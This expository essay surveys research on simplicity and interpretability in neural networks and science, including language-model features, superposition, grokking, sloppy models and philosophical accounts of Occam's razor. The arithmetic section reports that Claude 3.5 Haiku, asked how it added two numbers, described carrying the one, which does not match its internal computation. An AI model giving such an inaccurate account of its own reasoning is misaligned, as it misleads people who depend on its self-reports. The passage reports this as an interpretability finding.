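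Part of the agreement is unavoidable because networks usually start out giving every class about the same probability, and those that succeed end close to the correct labels, so their paths have nearly the same endpoints. But they all deviate from the shortest route in a similar way, possibly because they learn easy images before confusing ones. The architectures differed more on new images than on training images. The experiment measured only predictions, so two networks on the same path can still compute their answers in different ways.

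The same group attributes the shared path to the task. Mao, Griniasty and colleagues (2023), in *A Picture of the Prediction Space of Deep Networks*, point out that typical inputs vary strongly in a few directions and weakly in many others, over a very wide range of strengths. *An Analytical Characterization of Sloppiness in Neural Networks* (2025) uses linear models to argue that this structure, rather than any lack of flexibility in the networks, keeps the paths low-dimensional. In linear regression without noise, trained in small steps, the error along a direction with variation v shrinks like e^(−vt) over time t. At t = 10, a direction with v = 1 is almost completely learned, while one with v = 0.001 is only 1% learned. Any linear model trained on these inputs learns the directions in the same order, so its predictions at each stage depend on a limited number of them.

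### Circles and curves inside language models

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024), Joshua Engels and colleagues found that language models' internal states for the days of the week form a circle in calendar order, and the states for the months form another. They showed by intervention that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use these circles to answer questions about adding days or months. They also found signs that positions between two days have meaning, with early times of day shifted towards the previous day and late times towards the next.

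Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested that last idea on Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and GPT-2 XL. They fitted a smooth closed curve through the seven days and moved a model's state along it in equal increments. Each move hardly affected the model's later layers near a day but had a large effect between days, so the response looked like a staircase with seven steps. They also recorded the states for 22 clock times on each day. Of the variation between hours, 99.8% was outside the plane of the circle. Clock times shifted a state by at most 6 degrees around the circle, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart, and irrelevant phrases such as "very rainy" shifted it about as much as clock times did.

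In almost 33,000 excerpts of ordinary text, the states clustered around the seven days, with none on the arcs between them. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the model has seven discrete states arranged in a circle. The analyst creates the smooth curve by interpolating between them, as with the clock-face solutions that have a symmetry but no manifold. The circle is still useful structure, since seven points in calendar order have a much shorter description than seven unrelated points. Gupta and colleagues also mention a 2026 finding by Feucht and colleagues that a model can arrange a cyclic concept in a circle without using the circle to compute.

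A 2025 study by Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic gives better evidence of a curve that a model uses. When text has a fixed line width, a model has to predict where each line ends, which requires tracking how many characters the line already contains. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the states for different character counts lie along a curve that twists through about six dimensions. A straight line would have to be very long to keep 150 counts distinguishable, and a separate direction for each count would take 150 dimensions. The twisting curve avoids both problems. Parts of the model rotate this curve relative to a similar one for the line width, so that the two align when the line is nearly full. Interventions on the curve changed the predicted line breaks. Outside researchers cannot easily repeat the analysis because the model's weights are not public.

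### More features than neurons

A network can fit many curves, circles and other features into a limited number of neurons by overlapping them, as in the theory that explains how the loss falls as networks get wider. Nelson Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic studied this arrangement in 2022 and called it superposition. In one of their small models, five features share two dimensions by pointing to the corners of a regular pentagon.

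Suppose one of the five features is active with strength 1. Projecting the activation onto each feature's direction gives 1 for the active feature, 0.31 for its two neighbours and −0.81 for the other two, so a neuron that ignores everything up to 0.31 picks out the right feature. If two features that are not neighbours are active together, their values are 0.19 each, and the inactive feature between them gets 0.62, so the network gets all three wrong. Overlap helps only if features are rarely active at the same time. Higher dimensions have room for many more features with little overlap, because random directions are almost perpendicular.

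Researchers use sparse autoencoders to separate overlapping features in real models. In 2024, Adly Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic applied them to Claude 3 Sonnet, with dictionaries of up to 34 million directions. On average, fewer than 300 directions were active for any one token, and many directions had a recognizable meaning, such as a particular landmark. The model is therefore sparse for each input, but it is not parsimonious in its number of components, because it contains millions in total.

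The number of features is hard to determine because the researcher chooses the size of the dictionary, and a bigger dictionary often splits one feature into several narrower ones. About 65% of the directions in the largest dictionary were never active in a large sample of text, and the reconstructions left out up to about a third of the variation in the model's states. The method also assumes that the states are sums of a few directions, so a curve such as the one for character counts shows up as a chain of separate features.

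### Orbits without Newton's law

Physics offers a sharper test because the compact rule behind the data is known exactly. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a 109-million-parameter transformer on 20 billion tokens from ten million simulated solar systems. It predicted the positions of planets in new systems with an R² above 0.9999. Vafa and colleagues wanted to know whether the model had learned anything like Newton's law, which says that the force on a planet is proportional to its mass and the star's mass and inversely proportional to the square of the distance between them.

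They fine-tuned the model to output forces and then searched for the formula that best fit them. Five different samples of solar systems gave five different formulas, all nonsensical. Three did not involve distance, including one that was the cosine of the cosine of 2.19 times a mass. The same procedure recovered Newton's law when they used a predictor that received the true masses, distances and velocities.

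In a similar test, Vafa and colleagues took a model that had learned to predict moves in the board game Othello and fine-tuned it to output the whole board. The model often got the board wrong, but the legal moves on its predicted board matched those on the true board. This suggests that the model had kept the distinctions that matter for the next move and lost others.

Two replies in 2026 dispute what the orbit experiment shows. Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, argue that fine-tuning damages what it is supposed to measure. They repeated the experiment but left the pretrained network unchanged and fitted only a linear probe to its activations. The probe's output had a correlation of 0.91 with the true force in unfamiliar solar systems, compared with 0.45 for a linear fit to the raw positions and 0.05 for the fine-tuned model. A formula search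 on the probe's output recovered a term that falls with the square of the distance, plus some residual terms.

This shows that information about force is present in the network, but any accurate predictor would almost have to contain it. Over short steps, a planet's next position is its current position, plus its last displacement, plus a term proportional to its acceleration. The predictions therefore determine the acceleration, however the network arrives at them. Vafa and colleagues instead tested whether the network builds on Newtonian quantities when it learns something new from little data. They found that it does not, at least with their fine-tuning method, though other ways of adapting the network might give better results.

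Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, trace the failure to design choices. Vafa and colleagues had cut each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own random starting vector, so the network had to learn which bins are next to each other, and it did so only roughly. Liu and colleagues instead trained smaller networks on continuous coordinates and varied how many past positions each network could see. With two positions, a linear probe recovered the force almost perfectly (R² of 0.999). With 100, the probe recovered the force less accurately (R² of about 0.9) but recovered the size and orientation of the planet's ellipse with an R² of 0.998. The first network resembles Newton's account of orbits, and the second resembles Kepler's, which describes their shape without explaining it.

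The Keplerian network also predicted more accurately, because averaging over many past positions makes it less sensitive to noise. This higher accuracy matters more for the five-step argument than whether the original network contained the force. Both solutions are compact and fit the data, but selecting the network with the smaller error would have favored the one further from Newton's law.

### Arithmetic by many rough rules

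Language models also do arithmetic by combining many crude rules, rather than by the method taught in school. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues identified the neurons that matter most when a model answers a short arithmetic question, and sorted them by the pattern that activates them. Each neuron follows a rule such as favouring answers in a certain range or with certain final digits. For 47 + 85, suppose some neurons favour answers between 120 and 140, others favour answers that end in 2, and others favour multiples of three. Only 132 satisfies all three rules. Nikankin and colleagues found that such combinations explain most of the models' accuracy, and they call the mechanism a "bag of heuristics".

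Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark reported a more orderly mechanism in 2025. They found that several models of similar size store numbers on a helix, which combines a straight line for magnitude with circles for periodic properties such as the last digit, and that the models add by rotating along these circles. The two accounts overlap, since a neuron that favours answers ending in 2 is responding to a circle with a period of ten. The same year, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic found a similar division between magnitude and last digit in Claude 3.5 Haiku. For 36 + 59, one path through the model estimated the sum while another computed the last digit exactly. When asked how it had done the sum, the model instead described the standard method of carrying the one.

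In all these studies, the researchers had to decide in advance which patterns to look for, and those patterns account for most of the behaviour but not all of it. The studies also cover sums that a model answers without writing out any steps. The schoolbook rule for addition fits in a few lines, but a model can get most short sums right without containing the rule in that form.

### Two networks that draw the same skull

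The difference between what a network computes and how it does so is easiest to see in very small networks. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two networks that draw the same picture of a skull. Each network takes the coordinates of a pixel and returns its colour. Plotting a single neuron's activation at every pixel gives another picture, so a person can see everything that neuron does.

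The first network came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by repeatedly choosing the ones they liked. Kumar and colleagues converted it into a standard layered network, then trained a second network with the same layout, starting from random weights, in the usual way to match the skull. The two networks' pictures look identical. In the Picbreeder network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and separate neurons handle features such as the eyes and the mouth. In the trained copy, most neurons show irregular patches, and symmetry appears only in the final output.

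Changing one weight at a time confirmed the difference. Changing some weights in the Picbreeder network opened the skull's mouth or made it wink, while changes to the trained copy distorted the whole picture. Kumar and colleagues call the disorderly kind a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because the network handles one regularity in several disconnected pieces, and entangled because changing one thing disturbs others. They also looked for order hidden in combinations of neurons, by plotting the directions of greatest variation and by changing many weights at once, but the copy still appeared disorderly.

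The skull has a simple structure, and the copy reproduces the skull perfectly without using that structure. Step 4 of the argument compares the predictor's outputs with the truth, so it cannot distinguish between the two networks. An accurate network may therefore contain no compact rule even when the truth is compact, so an untidy network is not evidence that the truth is untidy.

The experiment is less informative about networks that have to generalize. The copy trained on every pixel, so there were no new cases where a symmetry rule would have helped. In the addition experiments, by contrast, the network trained on only 30% of the sums. Kumar and colleagues suspect that large language models are fractured too, and point out that GPT-3 could add up pencils, pens and erasers but gave the wrong total for the same numbers of chickens, ducks and geese. They acknowledge that such errors become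 rarer in larger models, but argue that the fracture may persist without visible errors. That makes the hypothesis difficult to test from a model's answers alone.

Some differences between networks are only differences in coordinates. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (Maiorca, 2026) describes each input by its angles to a fixed set of shared examples instead of by its raw activations. Networks trained separately on similar data give similar lists of angles, so the first part of one network can work with the last part of another without further training. Accurate networks thus often agree on which inputs resemble each other, but they may not reach their outputs by the same steps.

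### What pushes training towards simple solutions

Weight decay is the best-studied influence. It shrinks all weights slightly at every training step, so a solution that needs large weights is hard to maintain. Nanda and colleagues tracked their addition network through training by measuring its performance with only the five frequencies it ended up using, and with those five removed. The network had memorized the training sums after about 1,400 passes. Over the next 8,000 passes, the sine-and-cosine circuit formed gradually while accuracy on new sums stayed low. Weight decay then removed the memorized part, and accuracy on new sums jumped. With weaker decay the jump came much later, and without any regularization it never happened.

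Vikrant Varma and colleagues explained in 2023 why the amount of data affects whether a network memorizes its examples or learns a general rule. Suppose memorizing takes one unit of squared weight per example, and a general rule takes 1,000 units however many examples there are. Weight decay then favours memorizing with 500 examples and the rule with 5,000. The explanation implies that a network that has generalized can return to memorizing if its training set becomes small enough. When Varma and colleagues continued training such networks on a much smaller set of examples, accuracy on new cases collapsed.

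Other researchers have observed grokking without weight decay, and Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, encourage regularity directly. They train a second network, an autoencoder, to compress and rebuild the first network's internal states, and reward the first for states that the autoencoder can rebuild. On division modulo 97, this reduced the training steps before grokking by a factor of about 12 compared with weight decay alone. Without weight decay, the reduction was more than a hundredfold. These comparisons don't count the computation used to train the autoencoder. The method also produced more regular neurons in a network that draws a butterfly, though Sheppard and colleagues judged this by eye. Both experiments use toy problems in which regularity is known to help.

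For noise, the evidence is mostly theoretical. Guy Blanc and colleagues proved in 2020 that if random noise is added to the labels at every training step, a network that already fits the data keeps drifting towards solutions whose outputs are less sensitive to small changes in the weights. In three simple settings, they showed that the only stable end points are simple functions. For example, a network with one input and one hidden layer ends up with a curve that bends back and forth as little as the data allow. In practice the effect may be modest. Mao and colleagues found in their experiments that batch size, which controls how noisy the training steps are, changed the path of predictions much less than architecture did.

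Varied data can make memorizing impractical. When Nanda and colleagues trained on a larger share of the sums, the delay disappeared and the network generalized while it was still fitting the training data. In 2023, Allan Raventós and colleagues found a similar threshold in transformers trained to solve regression problems from a few examples in the input. Each problem was drawn from a fixed pool. With a small pool, a transformer behaved as if it were choosing among the problems it had seen. With a large enough pool, it matched ridge regression, even on problems from outside the pool.

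Fine-tuning on narrow data can also weaken what a network has learned. In the orbit experiment, the pretraining data covered a wide range of stellar masses, but the fine-tuning data contained only stars of a single mass. Internò and colleagues found that after fine-tuning, the network's neurons tracked the planet's speed and distance less closely but tracked mass as well as before.

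## Whether low dimension belongs to the world or to the limits of the data

The addition network learned a compact rule because clock addition has one. For most real systems nobody knows the true rule, and a simple model may predict well only because the data are too few or too noisy to show more detail. A group of physicists has worked out how much detail an experiment of a given size can support.

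### What one coin toss can reveal

*Maximizing the information learned from finite data selects a simple model* (Mattingly, Transtrum and colleagues, 2017) starts with a coin whose probability of heads, θ, is unknown. An analyst who plans to toss it n times first chooses a prior, a set of weights on the possible values of θ. The paper recommends the prior under which the tosses give the most information about θ on average, measured in bits.

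For a single toss, a prior with equal weight on every value between 0 and 1 yields only 0.28 bits, because most of those coins can land either way and the outcome hardly distinguishes between them. A prior with half its weight on a coin that always lands heads and half on one that always lands tails yields exactly one bit, because the toss shows which coin it is. No prior can yield more, since one toss has only two outcomes.

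With two tosses, a fair coin joins the list. Half of the time it gives one head and one tail, which neither extreme coin can do, but otherwise its results match those of one of them. Giving the fair coin a weight of 2/17, or about 12%, maximizes the information, raising it from 1 bit to 1.09 bits.

The same calculation gives the capacity of a noisy communication channel, and *Capacities and Optimal Input Distributions for Particle-Intensity Channels* (2020) carries it out for up to 50 tosses. At five tosses the fair coin splits into two candidates, which move apart as tosses are added, and at nine a new fair coin appears between them. For n tosses, an optimal prior never needs more than n + 1 candidates. *An Improved Lower Bound on Support Size of Capacity-Achieving Inputs* (2026) proves that the number grows at least as fast as √(n log log n), up to a constant factor. Mattingly and colleagues'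 scaling rule implies about n^(2/3). For the 10,000 tosses that John Kerrich made while interned during the Second World War, the rule gives about 460 candidates, ignoring constants.

The list of θ values is short because the experiment is short, while the coin is the same however many times it is tossed. The list will almost certainly leave out the true value of θ. Mattingly and colleagues don't regard this as a flaw, since a good large-scale theory ignores details that nobody can observe, but it is a flaw for forecasting. If the list was made for one toss and that toss lands heads, only the coin that always lands heads remains, so the analyst would predict heads forever. Mattingly and colleagues would choose a new prior before any further tosses, which they acknowledge goes beyond ordinary Bayesian updating. Their method shows how much detail an experiment can resolve, which is different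 from predicting what will happen next.

### Two isotopes that look like one

The next example has two parameters, the unknown decay rates of two isotopes present in equal amounts in a radioactive source. A Geiger counter measures the source at two times, the second about 2.7 times as late as the first. When the measurements are very noisy, the optimal prior has only two candidates: neither isotope decays, or both decay immediately. As the noise falls, new candidates appear first along the line where the two rates are equal, which is a simpler model with one rate. The prior gives weight to pairs of clearly different rates only when the noise is much lower.

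Suppose a source contains two isotopes, with 80% of one and 40% of the other remaining at the first measurement. The combined signal is 60% of its original strength at the first measurement and 31% at the second. A source with a single decay rate could give 63% and 28%. If the noise is 14 percentage points, nobody can tell the two sources apart, but if it is 2 points, their readings differ by about two standard deviations. Reducing the noise from 14 points to 2 takes about 50 times as many repetitions, which Mattingly and colleagues compare to the difference between a week's data and a year's.

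With a week's data, the model with one decay rate is the right choice, even though it is false. At a noise level of 10 points, the measurements yield 2.05 bits of information under that model and 1.87 bits under the model with two rates, with the standard uninformative prior, Jeffreys prior, on each. The larger model contains the smaller one, so it can always fit at least as well. The measurements yield less information under it because Jeffreys prior spreads weight over differences between the isotopes that the counter can't detect.

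This waste can distort conclusions about the parameters that matter. Mattingly and colleagues describe an experiment that is sensitive to one parameter, which lies between 0 and 1, and almost insensitive to several others, which have more room to vary when the first is large. Jeffreys prior weights each region by its volume, so with ten of these other parameters, it places 69% of its weight on values of the first above 0.9 before anyone collects data.

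The reason to drop a parameter that barely affects the predictions is that we can't learn anything about it from the experiment. Keeping it would add little risk of overfitting, because it can't make the predictions much worse.

### Sloppy models

Physicists call a model sloppy if its predictions depend strongly on a few combinations of its parameters and hardly at all on the rest. A simple relative of such models describes an enzyme that binds a molecule at rate a, releases it unchanged at rate b, and converts it into a product at rate c. Once the reaction is running steadily, its speed depends on the three rates only through c and the ratio

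$$K = \frac{b+c}{a}$$

If c = 1, an enzyme with a = 1 and b = 9 has K = 10, and so does an enzyme with a = 100 and b = 999. The two enzymes behave very differently at the level of single molecules, but no measurement of the steady speed can distinguish them.

In larger models, the insensitive combinations usually have small but nonzero effects, whose sizes are spread roughly evenly over many orders of magnitude. Suppose an experiment can distinguish 100 different values along the most sensitive combination, 10 along the next, then 1, then 0.1, and so on. Collecting 100 times as much data multiplies all these numbers by ten, which makes only one more combination measurable. Measuring the tenth would take 10¹⁴ times as much data, so in practice it requires a different kind of experiment.

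Transtrum, Machta and colleagues (2015), in *Sloppiness and Emergent Theories in Physics, Biology, and Beyond*, attribute the success of simple theories in physics to this kind of compression. Large-scale behaviour depends on very few combinations of the microscopic details, so a simple theory can describe it accurately however complicated the details are. They suggest that this is also why we can understand a complex world. If so, low dimension isn't only a product of small samples. For example, the steady speed of the reaction would depend on the three rates only through c and K even with unlimited data.

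But whether a system is low-dimensional depends on which predictions matter. *Information geometry for multiparameter models* (2021) points out that a model from systems biology stops being sloppy if experimenters measure each of its parameters separately. The enzyme is simple if we want to know the speed of the reaction, but more complicated if we want to design a drug that blocks the binding step. Calling the enzyme low-dimensional is therefore incomplete unless we specify what we want to predict and how precisely we can measure it.

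There may be no single best model of a system. *Minimax entropy* (2025) describes a range of useful models for the same data. Given a set of measured features, such as averages and correlations, the model with the highest entropy that matches them assumes nothing else about the system. The analyst then compares sets of the same size and keeps the one whose model leaves the least uncertainty. Repeating this for larger sets gives a series of models, each the best of its size, and the amount of data limits how large a set the analyst can safely use.

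### Forster and Sober on curve fitting

Philosophers used to treat simplicity as a rather mysterious virtue of theories. According to *Simplicity in Model Selection*, it came as a revelation when Malcolm Forster and Elliott Sober pointed out that statisticians had already built simplicity into mechanical rules. Forster and Sober's article, *How to Tell When Simpler, More Unified, or Less Ad Hoc Theories* (1994), is about choosing between families of curves, such as straight lines and parabolas. The traditional view was that data alone can't settle this choice, so it must depend on prior beliefs or a taste for simplicity. Forster and Sober replied with a result that Hirotugu Akaike had published in 1973. Under certain conditions, a good estimate of how accurately a family will predict new data is

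$$\frac{1}{n}\,(\ell - k)$$

where ℓ is the log-likelihood of the family's best-fitting curve (a measure of how well it fits) and k is the number of adjustable parameters. Fitting some of the noise raises ℓ by about k/2 on average, and errors in the estimated parameters cost about another k/2 on new data. Subtracting k corrects for both.

Suppose the true relationship is a slightly bent curve. The bend shifts the outcome by 0.05 for a typical input, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1. Leaving out the bend adds 0.05², or 0.0025, to the squared error, while estimating the bend from n examples adds 1/n. So even though the true relationship is bent, a straight line predicts better on average until there are more than 400 examples, after which the curve does.

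Forster and Sober's account is attractive because it derives the preference for simplicity from the goal of predicting accurately. An analyst who prefers the line at n = 100 therefore doesn't need to believe that the true relationship is linear. Forster and Sober also applied the idea to unified theories and to the distrust of ad hoc ones.

*Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, 2026) reports a consensus among later philosophers that the lessons of Akaike's formula are limited. For example, the formula does not help explain why astronomers should have preferred the Copernican system to the Ptolemaic one.

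Some critics argue that predictive accuracy is too weak a standard for a theory. Newton inferred the inverse-square law from several phenomena. The planets' periods grow as the 3/2 power of their distances from the sun, which requires a force that falls with the square of the distance. The planets' orbits also stay almost fixed in direction, whereas an exponent of 2.01 instead of 2 would turn each orbit by nearly two degrees per revolution. Measuring the exponent from either phenomenon thus gives the same value, but Akaike's formula does not separately reward this agreement. Two of the networks trained on planetary orbits show why that matters. The one whose internal states resembled Kepler's description predicted more accurately than the one whose states were closer to Newton's.

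The number of parameters is also an unreliable measure of a model's flexibility. The sine rule, for example, has one adjustable number but an infinite VC dimension. An account of simplicity based on the VC dimension avoids this problem.

### Simple classes as a means to an end

Sterkenburg (2023), in an earlier paper also titled *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*, bases such an account on the VC theorem, since classes with a smaller VC dimension come with stronger guarantees of finding nearly the best predictor they contain. Sterkenburg's argument has two premises:

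1. To have these guarantees, an analyst must keep the class simple.
2. The analyst should aim to have them.

The conclusion is that the analyst should keep the class simple. Neither premise is about whether the truth is simple. Sterkenburg calls this a means-ends argument because the analyst needs simplicity to learn reliably.

The second premise is weaker. Taken to the extreme, it would imply choosing a class with only one predictor, which has the best possible guarantee but leaves nothing to learn from the data. Sterkenburg answers that analysts always start with some knowledge of the problem, which limits how far they can reasonably simplify. The guarantee is also relative to the class, so learning from a simple class of bad predictors reliably produces a bad predictor.

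The computer scientist Pedro Domingos objected in 1999 that the theorems give no guidance on which small class to choose. Any small set of predictors has the same guarantee, even if each predictor is extremely complicated. In 2020 the philosopher Daniel Herrmann made the point with an "Anti-Occam" algorithm, which chooses from a small set of complicated predictors and has a guarantee parallel to that of the usual Occam algorithm. Sterkenburg accepts both observations. In his view, the argument concerns only the simplicity of classes, and whether one predictor is simpler than another depends on the language used to describe them.

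Kevin Kelly, a philosopher with his own theory of Occam's razor, raised a more basic objection. He thinks the razor should help scientists find the true theory, while learning theory is about passive prediction. People act on their beliefs, and their actions can change the process that generated the data. For example, if doctors start treating everyone with a high risk score, the score may stop predicting who falls ill. Sterkenburg accepts these points but sees them as limits on the scope of learning theory, so his argument holds only for people who accept prediction as the goal.

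Deep learning poses a practical problem. Yann LeCun and colleagues advised in 1989 that a network should have as few free parameters as possible, and researchers today do nearly the opposite. In 2026, Sterkenburg extended the argument to cases where the analyst isn't willing to commit to one small class. The analyst lists many classes in advance, simple ones and complicated ones, and gives each a weight w, with weights that add up to at most 1. The method then picks the predictor with the smallest sum of its training error and a penalty, which, leaving constants aside, is

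$$\sqrt{\frac{V+\ln(1/w)+\ln(1/\delta)}{n}}$$

where V is the VC dimension of the predictor's class and δ is the permitted chance of failure. Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis introduced this method, called structural risk minimization, in 1974.

Suppose the list includes a class with V = 3 and w = 1/2 and another with V = 50 and w = 1/4, and δ is 0.05. With 1,000 examples, the penalties are 0.08 and 0.23, so the method selects the larger class only if that class's training error is more than 15 percentage points lower. With 100,000 examples, a difference of 1.5 points is enough. As in the isotope example, more data justify a more complicated model even though the system has not changed.

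The extension makes the preference for simplicity much easier to apply, but the analyst still has to choose the list and the weights. An analyst who gives a complicated class a large weight and most simple classes tiny ones gets an equally valid guarantee. The argument also covers explicit penalties better than large neural networks, whose bias toward some solutions comes largely from the training procedure. Sterkenburg acknowledges that standard learning theory seems unable to explain why such networks generalize.

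### When a complex model is the better choice

Dubova and colleagues, drawing on scientific practice, agree that simplifying assumptions help when they are right. For example, there is little evidence that complex models predict reoffending, or the futures of vulnerable families, better than models with a few important variables. But wrong assumptions can make a model show patterns that don't exist. Simple models of brain activity, for instance, can show oscillations when the activity is only changing slowly across space and time.

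Such errors can also misdirect later research. Dubova and others simulated a community of scientists whose models couldn't fully capture the world they were investigating. Some chose experiments that would test their current models, and others chose experiments at random. Random choice led to better models in every setting the study covered.

This doesn't contradict the argument from limited data, because that argument supports only parsimony by constraints, meaning that a model can fit few different patterns. People who want an explanation usually hope for parsimony by components, meaning few causes or rules. Suppose the hospital's model of blood pressure includes fifty causes, and earlier laboratory work has already fixed the strength of each. The hospital doesn't have to estimate any of these strengths from the 100 patients, so the small sample is no reason to leave any causes out.

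A model with few components can also give a misleading explanation. In an example from Dubova and colleagues, the estimated relationship between the price of a Lego set and the minimum age printed on its box can be positive, negative or absent, depending on whether the model includes the number and weight of the pieces. A model based on age alone might predict prices reasonably well, but a manager couldn't use it to work out how printing a higher age on the same box would change the price.

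Data can look simpler or more complex than the process that produced them. Psychologists often find linear trends, partly because people differ in many unmeasured ways and the data are too limited to reveal finer patterns. Dubova and colleagues emphasize that this doesn't mean human psychology is linear. Natural selection is the opposite case, a simple mechanism that produces extremely varied outcomes.

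Dubova and colleagues' boldest claim is that very flexible models can extract reliable information even from small datasets. They base this on double descent, but the evidence is mixed. The second descent ends in good predictions when a few hidden factors drive the measurements, and in useless ones when the measurements are unrelated. The fitting procedure also constrains the model, because it favors small coefficients. Dubova and colleagues partly concede this when they suggest judging the parsimony of the whole modelling process, including the fitting procedure, instead of the model alone. By that standard, many overparameterized models are less complex than they look.

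Scientists usually start with a simple model and add to it. One recommended alternative is to first fit a complex model, to find whatever structure the data contain, and then compress it into a simple one. For example, psychologists trained a complex machine learning model on the Moral Machine dataset, which contains about 40 million decisions on moral dilemmas, and used it to improve simpler, theory-based models of moral judgment. In several studies, simple models distilled from complex ones captured more of the structure than simple models trained directly on the data. The strategy is promising where data are plentiful, but if a hospital had data on only 100 patients, its complex model would mostly reflect the assumptions built into it, and so would the simple model made from it.

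### Prediction without understanding

Scientists may not need to compress a complex model that predicts well. Climate science had already raised the question of whether they lose anything important by leaving such a model as it is before large neural networks. In 2010 the philosophers Johannes Lenhard and Eric Winsberg argued that the parts of a climate model, such as those for clouds and oceans, are so entangled that researchers often can't trace the model's success or failure to any one of them. Modellers adjust the parts to work together, so a mistake in one can compensate for a mistake in another. On this view, a good match with the observed climate supports the model as a whole but is only weak evidence that its account of clouds is right.

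In 2022, the physicist Mario Krenn and his colleagues imagined an oracle whose scientific predictions are always correct. They thought it would have an enormous effect on science, but that scientists would still not be satisfied without knowing how the predictions come about. Following the philosopher Henk de Regt, they hold that someone understands a theory if they can see its characteristic consequences without doing the exact calculations. They also proposed a test in which an AI system teaches a theory to a student and a referee then questions both. If the referee can't distinguish the quality of their explanations, the AI counts as having understood the theory.

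The standard is demanding, but it has the advantage of not depending on the system's internal structure. A network with thousands of overlapping rules could meet it if it can produce a compact explanation that a person can use, but perfect prediction alone would not be enough.

Lisa Schut, Been Kim and colleagues ran a related experiment with chess in 2023. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself and became far stronger than any human. The researchers looked for directions in its internal states that corresponded to strategic concepts, and discarded those that also appeared in human games. They then gave four grandmasters positions in which AlphaZero's move depended on one of the remaining concepts. After studying AlphaZero's moves in some of these positions, all four players found its moves more often in new positions.

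Four players are too few to show how much of the improvement came from the concepts rather than from practice with an unfamiliar style. The researchers had also kept only concepts that a weaker version of AlphaZero could learn from examples. The experiment therefore shows that people can learn some of AlphaZero's knowledge from a few examples, but not how much of the program's strength has no such compact form.
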